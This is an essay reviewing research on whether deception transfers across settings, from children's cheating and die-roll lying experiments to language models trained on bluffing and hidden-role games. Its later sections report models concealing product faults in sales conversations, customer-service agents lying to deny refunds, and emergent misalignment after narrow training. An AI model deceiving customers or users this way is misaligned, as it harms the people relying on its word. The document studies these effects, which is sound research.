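How often people lie may also depend partly on how hard lying is. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) had 40 people roll a die 90 times in a cup where only they could see it, and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. The participants had to remember two, five or eight letters at the same time, and they exaggerated less when they had more letters to remember. They may have done so because a roll earned nothing if they forgot the letters, but the result was similar in a second experiment without that rule.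 A third experiment did not confirm the result. If people lie less when lying takes more effort, practice that makes lying easier could also make them more willing to lie.

### Cheating in different settings

Most of the evidence on willingness comes from studies of cheating, since experimenters can tempt people to cheat without telling them to. In the 1920s, the American researchers Hartshorne and May examined children's moral knowledge in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, and for *Studies in Deceit* (1928) they gave about 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. In one kind of test, children marked their own work with an answer key after the researchers had secretly recorded their original answers. In others, children could peek during a task meant to be done with eyes shut, exaggerate their scores in athletic contests, or keep coins that came with a puzzle.

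Hartshorne and May found that children who cheated in one way were only slightly more likely than others to cheat in another. The average correlation between different kinds of test was about 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. They concluded that honesty is mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations, much as Thorndike had concluded about mental skills.

The psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed their results in *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963) and found a modest common factor. Some children were somewhat more honest than others across the tests, but they did not divide neatly into honest and dishonest.

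A weak tendency like this can still be useful for prediction if we observe it often enough. The accidents of any one test, such as a child's mood or an easy chance to peek, partly cancel out over several tests. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, then the average of n tests correlates with the average of n others as follows:

correlation = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With nine tests and r = 0.23, this gives 2.07 / 2.84, or 0.73. The table also shows how well the nine tests would predict a single new test.

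| Tests averaged | Correlation with the average of as many new tests | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

The last column never rises above 0.48, however many tests we add. We could therefore predict fairly well who will cheat most over a year, but much less well whether a particular person will lie on a single occasion, such as an interview with an auditor.

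These correlations can exist without any transfer, since a child may have found both tests tempting from the start. The consistency that Frank and Ekman found in how honest each man looked can also exist without transfer.

Recent studies have also found weak consistency. In *How often do you cheat?*, Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024) gave 63 students three chances to exaggerate for small payments. They could claim to have found a difference between two identical pictures, overstate how many balls they had thrown into a bucket, or overstate how long they had held a chin-up. A hidden camera recorded the throws and the chin-ups.

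The table compares how many tasks students cheated on with how many we would expect if cheating on one task were unrelated to cheating on another.

| Tasks in which a student cheated | Students observed | Students expected with no connection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9 |
| One | 28 | 24 |
| Two | 17 | 23 |
| All three | 10 | 7 |

Leisge and colleagues concluded that the extent of a person's dishonesty was stable across the tasks. They based this on a test that found no significant evidence of more than a small amount of variation, which is not the same as evidence of stability. The counts look much like what chance would produce. They are also somewhat uncertain, because they add up to 92 cases of cheating, while the figures for the separate tasks add up to 103. A student who miscounted by a single throw would also have been classed as a cheat.

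Other studies have found modest links between dishonesty in one setting and behaviour in another. In *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, 65 people first decided how often to obey a pointless rule that cost them money to follow. Those who obeyed more often tended to report lower die rolls about a week later (r = −0.29). *What Deters Crime?* compared cheating on a die task with people's estimates of how likely they were to commit various crimes. The correlation was 0.08 across five countries, but 0.20 in Germany and 0.26 in the United States.

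Personality questionnaires might do better, since they ask about many situations. Honesty-humility is a personality trait that includes sincerity, fairness and little temptation to break rules for gain. Leisge and colleagues measured it because earlier research had linked it to dishonest behaviour, but in their study it did not significantly predict whether or how much people cheated. With 63 people, they could easily have missed a weak effect.

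### Lies that grow with repetition

If willingness to deceive carries over from one occasion to the next, a person who lies repeatedly may start to lie more. In 2016, Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and others tested this in an experiment that also varied who gained from the lies.

Each participant saw photographs of glass jars containing between £15 and £35 in pennies, and advised a partner on how much money was in each. The partner, who was working for the experimenters, supposedly saw a smaller picture only briefly and had to rely on the advice. In one block of 60 trials, both would earn most if the partner's estimate was accurate. The participant's honest advice in this block showed how much they thought each jar contained. In the other blocks, one or both would earn more if the partner guessed too high, and the participant believed the partner didn't know this.

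The researchers could then measure each lie in pounds by subtracting the participant's honest estimate from the advice. The table gives the results for 55 people.

| Who gained if the partner guessed too high | Average exaggeration | Change over 60 trials |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, at the partner's expense | £7.11 | Grew |
| Both | £12.84 | Grew |
| The partner, at the participant's expense | −£0.16 | No significant change |

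People lied most when both would gain, so they cared about their partners' earnings as well as their own. But they hardly lied at all in the last row, so there was too little lying there to show whether it would grow. Garrett and colleagues so ran a second experiment, with 25 people, in which a lie benefited either the participant or the partner and cost the other nothing. Lying began at similar levels in both cases. It grew when the participant gained but not significantly when the partner did, and the difference in growth was significant.

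Researchers scanned the brains of 25 participants in the first experiment. As these participants kept lying for their own gain, a region associated with emotion, consisting mostly of the amygdala, responded less to each pound of exaggeration. The more this response fell from one lie to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow. The researchers suggested that lying for oneself feels bad at first and that the feeling fades with repetition. That is plausible, but the amygdala responds to many things, so its activity can't show what the participants felt. In Makin's *Liar, Liar*, Garrett speculates that the same mechanism may lie behind escalating risk-taking or violence.

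This experiment isolates the purpose of a lie unusually well, because only the beneficiary changed while the advice, the listener and the jars stayed the same. If the results apply outside the laboratory, the woman's lies to her husband would stay about the same size while she was saving for his party, and might start to grow once she was keeping the money for herself.

The participants would not necessarily become more convincing liars, because they never found out whether their partners had believed them and so couldn't learn what worked. The experiment also leaves open whether willingness built up for one end carries over to another, because the researchers looked at how lies grew within each block. To test this, some people could lie about 60 jars for their own gain while others gave honest advice, and then both groups could lie for a partner's gain. If the first group then told bigger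 lies, willingness would have carried over to the new beneficiary.

### Whether the growth is reliable

Attempts to find the same growth in other tasks have had mixed results. In the first die experiment by Reis and colleagues, the average reported roll fell slightly, from 3.82 in the first half to 3.70 in the second, where honest reports would average 3.5. They wondered whether people had lost interest in the money, because every roll counted towards their pay, whereas Garrett's participants expected to be paid for one random trial. Their next experiment tried both payment methods and found no significant growth with either.

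Belot and van de Ven cite a review of 90 studies in which people reported the result of a coin toss, a die roll or something similar. Where people had repeated chances to lie, lying showed no clear trend. *Honesty requires time*, a reply to an experiment with repeated die rolls, points out that lying appeared only at the beginning.

Other experiments have found that dishonesty increases. *Beyond monetary value* reports that cheating rose from 11% of cases in the first block of a task to 45% in the last when people were earning money, and from 27% to 63% when they were earning points. In *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty*, people were markedly more dishonest the second time they played a guessing game. None of these studies, including those that found no increase, used the jars, so none is a close replication.

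Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, looked for a more extreme change. (Ariely had also worked on the experiment with the jars.) Thirty-six students judged which side of a box held more dots, and earned ten times as much for answering "right" as for "left", whether or not the answer was correct. By the end, 19 of them were giving the better-paid answer every time. They also answered faster once they started doing this, which suggests that they had stopped looking closely at the dots.

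In a second experiment, 15 of 78 people ended up cheating continuously, some of them from the first trial rather than after a gradual slide. Reeck and Ariely then offered everyone the option of equal pay for both answers. The 44 people who took it no longer favoured either side in their answers, so any habit of cheating did not last once the incentive was gone. In another experiment, 45% of people who saw their running earnings ended up cheating continuously, compared with 10% of those who saw how often they had chosen each side.

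Results also vary on how the beneficiary affects cheating. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found more dishonesty when people could earn a bonus for themselves than for somebody else. But *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* reports that people cheated more readily when charity could benefit at no cost to them. These studies compare how much people cheated for each beneficiary, and people could cheat a lot for a good cause without cheating more over time.

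Bartoš, in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, examined 286 statistical results from 99 articles and estimated that few would replicate and that many studies were missing from the published record. The growth of self-serving lies is therefore a reasonable hypothesis with some support, and the evidence that it depends on who benefits comes mainly from the 2016 experiments.

### The same liars with less to gain

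Belot and van de Ven tested more directly whether a habit of lying survives when the reason for it weakens. Students in Amsterdam played as sellers or buyers. The seller drew a red or green card, and the buyer had to guess its colour. Sellers wanted buyers to guess green, whatever the card was. After the seller claimed a colour, the two talked face to face for 90 seconds.

One group of sellers started with a strong incentive to lie, earning €30 if the buyer guessed green and nothing otherwise. When the card was red, they lied 87% of the time. After six to eight rounds, the payments changed to €18 and €12, and the same sellers lied only 27% of the time. Sellers who had started with the smaller incentive had lied 48% of the time, so practice at lying had not made the first group more inclined to lie.

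A second experiment, in which people chatted by computer, had a similar result. Sellers who had moved from the large incentive to the small one lied 37% of the time, compared with 49% for sellers who had faced the small incentive throughout, but the difference was not significant. Lying had also become less common in the group whose pay never changed, which is the opposite of what happened with the jars.

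The sellers probably didn't forget how to lie when their pay changed. Buyers who heard them claim a green card were, if anything, slightly more confident it was true than buyers who heard the claim from sellers without that earlier practice. This is only a rough sign of skill, since some of the claims were true and the sellers chose when to lie, but it illustrates how far willingness can fall without a visible loss of skill. The low correlations between Hartshorne and May's tests likewise don't show that skill at deception is narrow, because a child who cheated in class and not at a party may have been able to cheat at both.

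Belot and van de Ven also asked people how often they played bluffing games such as poker, but did not use the answers in this study. A poker player who never lies at work may still have learned something from poker that would help her lie there. To find out, someone would have to ask her to lie. Even if she fooled every interviewer, the test wouldn't show whether she lies at work without being asked, for example by altering an invoice.

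## Whether findings about people apply to language models

Researchers can train one copy of a language model on a bluffing game, leave another copy alone, and give both the same new task. They can't do this with a poker player, because there is no copy of her who never played.

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust in training. Models learn so differently from people that we can't assume findings about chess pupils or children who work in markets also apply to models.

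### How models learn differently

Before teaching a language model a particular task, developers train it to predict a vast range of text, in which people lie for nearly every reason people have. Because that text shows the same methods serving many ends, the model's skill at deception should be broad. But this training should also make further practice less useful, just as extra practice at simple addition barely helped adults who could already add. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) found that language models playing Mafia, a game in which a hidden minority tries to avoid detection, were harder to detect than human players. Much of that skill presumably came from their earlier training, though it isn't clear which part of training is responsible. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies that an older GPT-3 model failed at even in simple scenarios,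 and the cause could be its size, memorised text or newer training methods.

A model also uses one set of weights for everything, so training that improves its poker may affect how it writes an email. Transfer should be wider when two tasks benefit from the same change to the weights. People don't forget how to write a letter when they take up poker, but training a model on one task can damage its unrelated abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

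Models also get far more practice than people. In one experiment described below, a model trained for about 52,000 games. At eight one-hour games a day, a person would need almost 18 years to play that many. If the games are all alike, so much practice should make transfer narrower, as Taatgen's model predicts for people. Practice against many opponents in many different games could make it broader.

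The last difference is in what training rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task many times, and training makes whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely. A model that learns a bluffing game this way always gets feedback on whether it succeeded, which everyday liars rarely get. Rewarding only the outcome should produce wider transfer than copying examples, since the model can find a method that works in general. But it also strengthens any trick that beats the training opponent, even though the trick may be useless against anyone else.

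### From poker to mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker. Kuhn poker has a deck of three cards, and a player who holds the lowest card can win only by bluffing the other into folding. Each model played against itself and was rewarded only for winning. The researchers then gave each model eight standard tests, six in mathematics and two in science and other subjects.

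For comparison, they had another copy of each model imitate 25,000 winning games by a stronger model. The table shows average scores on the eight tests.

| Model | Before game training | After imitating games | After playing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
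| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Poker alone raised the first model's score to 43.4%, almost as much as all three games together. Chess lessons did not produce this kind of far transfer in the large English trial.

The likely explanation is that the games and the mathematics shared more than they seem to. These models write out their reasoning before they act. In poker, a model would write that folding loses one chip, that calling with the lowest card loses two, and that it should therefore fold. Liu and colleagues used another model to look for such habits. Late in the first model's training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. When they left out a step that keeps training stable, the model stopped writing out its reasoning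 and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%, though a model that has broken down like this might do badly at almost anything. Children playing chess don't practise writing out solutions, so the theory of identical elements could explain both results.

The gain also depended on the model. The three "base" models, which had little training in answering questions, gained between 8 and 10.5 percentage points. The other two, which had already had such training, gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Part of the base models' gain may have come from learning to use knowledge they already had.

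Liu and colleagues also tested the models on an unfamiliar game called Truth and Deception, against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The untrained model won 49.6% of its games, the model trained on poker won 81.6%, and the model trained only on tic-tac-toe won 79.9%. Tic-tac-toe has no hidden information and nothing to bluff about, so it serves as an active control. Training on it raised the win rate by 30 percentage points, compared with 32 for poker. When the specialist models played one another at Truth and Deception, the poker specialist won 45.4% of its games and the tic-tac-toe specialist won 48.7%. Practice at bluffing seems to have added little or nothing to what any game would have taught.

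### Learning by reward and learning by imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer in the reverse direction, from mathematics to other tasks. They first compared more than 20 existing models that were good at mathematics. Those trained with reinforcement learning generally did better on other tasks than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. But the models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment.

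Researchers trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's written solutions. Another received a reward whenever its final answer was correct. The table shows average scores on three groups of four tests.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning, such as science and coding | Other language tasks, such as following instructions |
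|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Imitation | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reward | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

(Huan and colleagues give 60.0% instead of 51.0%, but their four separate scores average 51.0%.)

Both copies improved greatly at mathematics, but the imitating copy lost more than half of its score on other language tasks. In one example, Huan and colleagues asked each copy to write a resignation email to a boss, and compared its word choices with those the original model would have preferred. The rewarded copy differed in 14 places and the imitating copy in 158, with many additions such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively". The imitating copy had learned to write as if working through a hard problem, and did so even in a simple email.

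To measure transfer, Huan and colleagues use an index:

transferability index = average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain in mathematics × 100

For language tasks, the index was 29.3 for the rewarded copy and −41.2 for the imitating one. But a relative gain can be misleading when a model starts from a low score. Nearly nine tenths of the rewarded copy's gain on language tasks came from a single test of answering questions in conversation, where its score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. On following instructions, its score rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%. Scores on a planning test rose from 10.7% to at least 65% with either kind of training, which could mean the model had mostly learned to give answers in the expected form.

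The evidence that imitation does harm is stronger than the evidence that reward brings broad benefits. But the copy trained to imitate learned from another model's writing, while the rewarded copy learned from its own attempts, so imitation itself may not have caused the harm. If the result holds for deception, a model trained to copy a swindler's letters might pick up their style but lose other abilities it would need to tell a new lie.

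### Learning what other people believe

A liar has to keep track of what the listener believes. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, to do this. The model trained by answering questions about stories in which, for example, people enter and leave rooms while others move objects, so some end up with false beliefs about where the objects are. Sarangi and Salam trained seven copies of the model on different combinations of three sets of stories and conversations.

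The copies improved a great deal on the kinds of question they were trained on. On a set of stories that none of them had been trained on, they scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model scored 59.2% when told to reason step by step. Training sometimes lowered scores, as when one copy trained on a single set scored 14.5% on another, where the untrained model had scored 27%.

Sarangi and Salam conclude that one copy of the model learned statistical patterns in its practice stories, which all came from templates, instead of learning to follow the characters' beliefs. It practised questions about what one person thinks, what one person thinks another thinks, and so on up to three levels. It then scored 94.2% on questions with four levels, which it had never practised. That looks like successful transfer, but its scores on the easier questions were 73.3%, 77.5% and 86.7%, rising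 as the questions got harder. Anyone following the characters' beliefs should do worse as the questions get harder.

This contrasts with the three-year-olds who began to deceive after lessons about mental states. The children already had some understanding of people to build on and were learning from an adult, while the model was trained only with a reward for the right answer.

Transfer between negotiation tasks has been more successful. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model separately on six tasks, including haggling over a price, dividing up goods and scheduling a meeting, and tested each version on all six. Training on one task helped with others that had a similar structure. Training on a task with several issues to bargain over helped with nearly all the others, while training on tasks with an unusual structure helped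 with none. Thorndike would have expected roughly this pattern, although he might not have predicted which tasks counted as similar.

### From one hidden role to another

He, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the question about deception, reported in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three games in which a hidden minority tries to fool a majority that is trying to find it. In Werewolves, for instance, two players secretly kill the others one by one and have to avoid suspicion when everyone votes on whom to execute. They then tested the model on three games it had never played, including Resistance, in which spies sabotage missions, and Chameleon, in which one player has to pretend to know a secret word.

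The model first imitated turns from 292 winning games by stronger models. It then played against another model, Gemma-3-27B, and was rewarded for winning. In each of 180 rounds of training, it played 36 starting positions eight times each, for a total of 51,840 games. The table shows how often the model won as the majority and as the hidden minority, across all six games.

| Side | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reward |
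|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Gemma-3-27B, as in training | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority | Qwen3.8-27B, never met before | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden minority | Gemma-3-27B, as in training | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden minority | Qwen3.8-27B, never met before | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The majority's gains carried over to a new opponent. Reward raised the deceivers' win rate by 22.5 percentage points against Gemma, the opponent they had practised on, but did not raise it against the new one. The model had apparently learned how to fool Gemma in particular, much as the poker player may have learned how to fool five friends.

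The deceivers gained about 11 points against the new opponent at the imitation stage. The games they imitated came from contests with nine other models, so the variety may have helped. But imitation also made the model more coherent, which would help against any opponent.

Transfer to new games is harder to judge. Against Gemma, the model's win rate on the three new games rose from 39.7% after imitation training to 54.4% after reward training, but He and colleagues chose that stopping point because results on the new games were best there. A second run scored only 38.1% at the same point. Ten more runs, which used half as many games in each round and did not select the stopping point this way, averaged 45.8% at the end, so a typical gain is probably closer to 6 percentage points than 15.

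Part of the improvement in the new games also had little to do with deceiving anyone. Spies in Resistance sabotaged 98% of missions, up from 64%. A caught Chameleon can still win by guessing the secret word, and the success rate of these guesses rose from 78% to 92%. With 60 more rounds of training, the model improved further on the games it was practising, but its spies' wins fell from 52 of 60 games to 27. One caught Chameleon said it needed to eat some cheese, then guessed its own clue as the secret word.

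In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had less success with rewards for winning. Their model's average reward in Werewolf reached 0.88 out of 1 during training and then fell back to 0.38. A game can be won or lost for many reasons, so its outcome is weak evidence of which remarks were useful. The model trained by He and colleagues may have done better because it began by imitating good play and because its training compared eight games from each starting position. When Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded a specific skill, such as directing the other players' votes towards an innocent person, models generally improved at it. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether that skill worked in a different deception.

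### A new reason to deceive

He et al. changed the rules, the roles and the opponent, but in every game the model deceived in order to win.

They also tested the model on deception for a different end, using the simulated conversations in AI-LieDar. In these, an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product it is selling. The table shows how the model's behaviour changed.

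| Training | Truthful | Partial lie, such as concealing or evading | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| Imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| Imitation and 180 rounds of reward | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| Imitation and 240 rounds of reward | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

A similar change had occurred in the games during the reward stage. The model's hidden players made fewer statements they knew to be false and more often accused people they knew to be innocent, which the other players could not disprove from the record. A style of deceiving therefore seems to have carried over from winning a game to selling a product. But the test classified the assistant's answers without measuring whether the customer believed them, so we don't know whether the model had become better at deceiving customers. The test also didn't include a comparison with a model that had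 practised an honest game, and the earlier tic-tac-toe example shows why that comparison matters.

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to deceive for one end and measured how convincing it was for another while everything else stayed the same. The equivalent experiment on people is missing too, but the one on models would be much easier to run. An experimenter could have a model practise defending a false story, tell it that success will earn money for a charity, and then change the beneficiary by editing one sentence. Exact copies of the model could serve as the comparison groups. The main difficulty would be showing that the model's behaviour depended on the stated beneficiary. If the model ignored that sentence, its equal success in both cases would not be evidence about the effect of changing the end.

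### New abilities and old ones

If a model does well at a new deception after training, the training may have taught it something or brought out an ability it already had. According to He et al., it is still debated whether reinforcement learning with this kind of reward does more than bring out existing abilities. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) proposes that, for questions about beliefs, such training makes models more reliable without giving them new ways of reasoning.

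One way to investigate is to let the untrained model try many times. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an untrained model tells a convincing lie in 2% of attempts and a trained one in 60%. The untrained model has an 87% chance of producing at least one convincing lie in 100 attempts, so it could already lie convincingly, and training made it do so more often.

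The distinction between an existing ability and a new one becomes less clear in a long conversation. If a deception needs 20 good answers in a row and an untrained model gives a good answer half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. Training the model to give a good answer 95% of the time raises the success rate to 36%. The model could already produce each answer, but completing the deception is in practice a new ability.

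If a model learned to deceive from text about all kinds of liars, the ability was probably never tied to one purpose, so using it for a new purpose would hardly count as transfer from the later training. The tic-tac-toe results fit this explanation. An instruction-tuned version of the model, with none of this game training, won 75.5% of its games of Truth and Deception, not far behind the poker specialist.

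All these training experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and the strongest models may behave differently. He and colleagues found no steady trend with size. The gain from reward on new games was 4 points for their smallest model, 15 for the middle one and 7 for the largest.

### Narrow training and willingness to deceive

A language model's willingness to deceive can spread far beyond the task it was trained on. In 2025, Jan Betley and others trained models to write computer code with security flaws. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the models could become broadly misaligned, which showed in their answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation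 without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised one model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) includes a control model trained on sound data from the same field. With financial data, the honesty score was 49.3 after sound examples and 21.2 after subtly flawed ones. The difference was smaller with mathematics, 56.9 against 46.0.

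In Hartshorne and May's tests, a child who cheated in one way was only slightly more likely to cheat in another, so narrow training may change willingness to deceive more broadly in a model than experience does in a person. The comparison is loose, because nobody trained the children to cheat. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of narrow training varied from question to question, and that they could partly predict where it would appear from the model's internal activity before the training. These studies measure how often a model gives harmful or dishonest answers, not whether its lies become more convincing, so they are not evidence that skill at deception transfers.

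Training can also change how often a model's lies succeed without clearly changing how often it lies. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a simulation in which a customer-service agent knows that a customer is entitled to something the company would rather not give, such as a refund. The researchers trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on conversations that a judge had graded for lying. When the agent had a business reason to lie, 47% of conversations contained lies before training and 52% did after training that favoured lying, a difference that could be due to chance. When it had no such reason, the share of its lies that succeeded rose from 41% to 77%.

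But success rose almost as much, to 76%, in copies trained to favour honesty. The researchers therefore attribute the increase to practice with these conversations, regardless of which behaviour the training rewarded. If they are right, a model can get better at lying while it is being trained to be honest. However, the training and the test both concerned customer service, and the "customer" was another language model.
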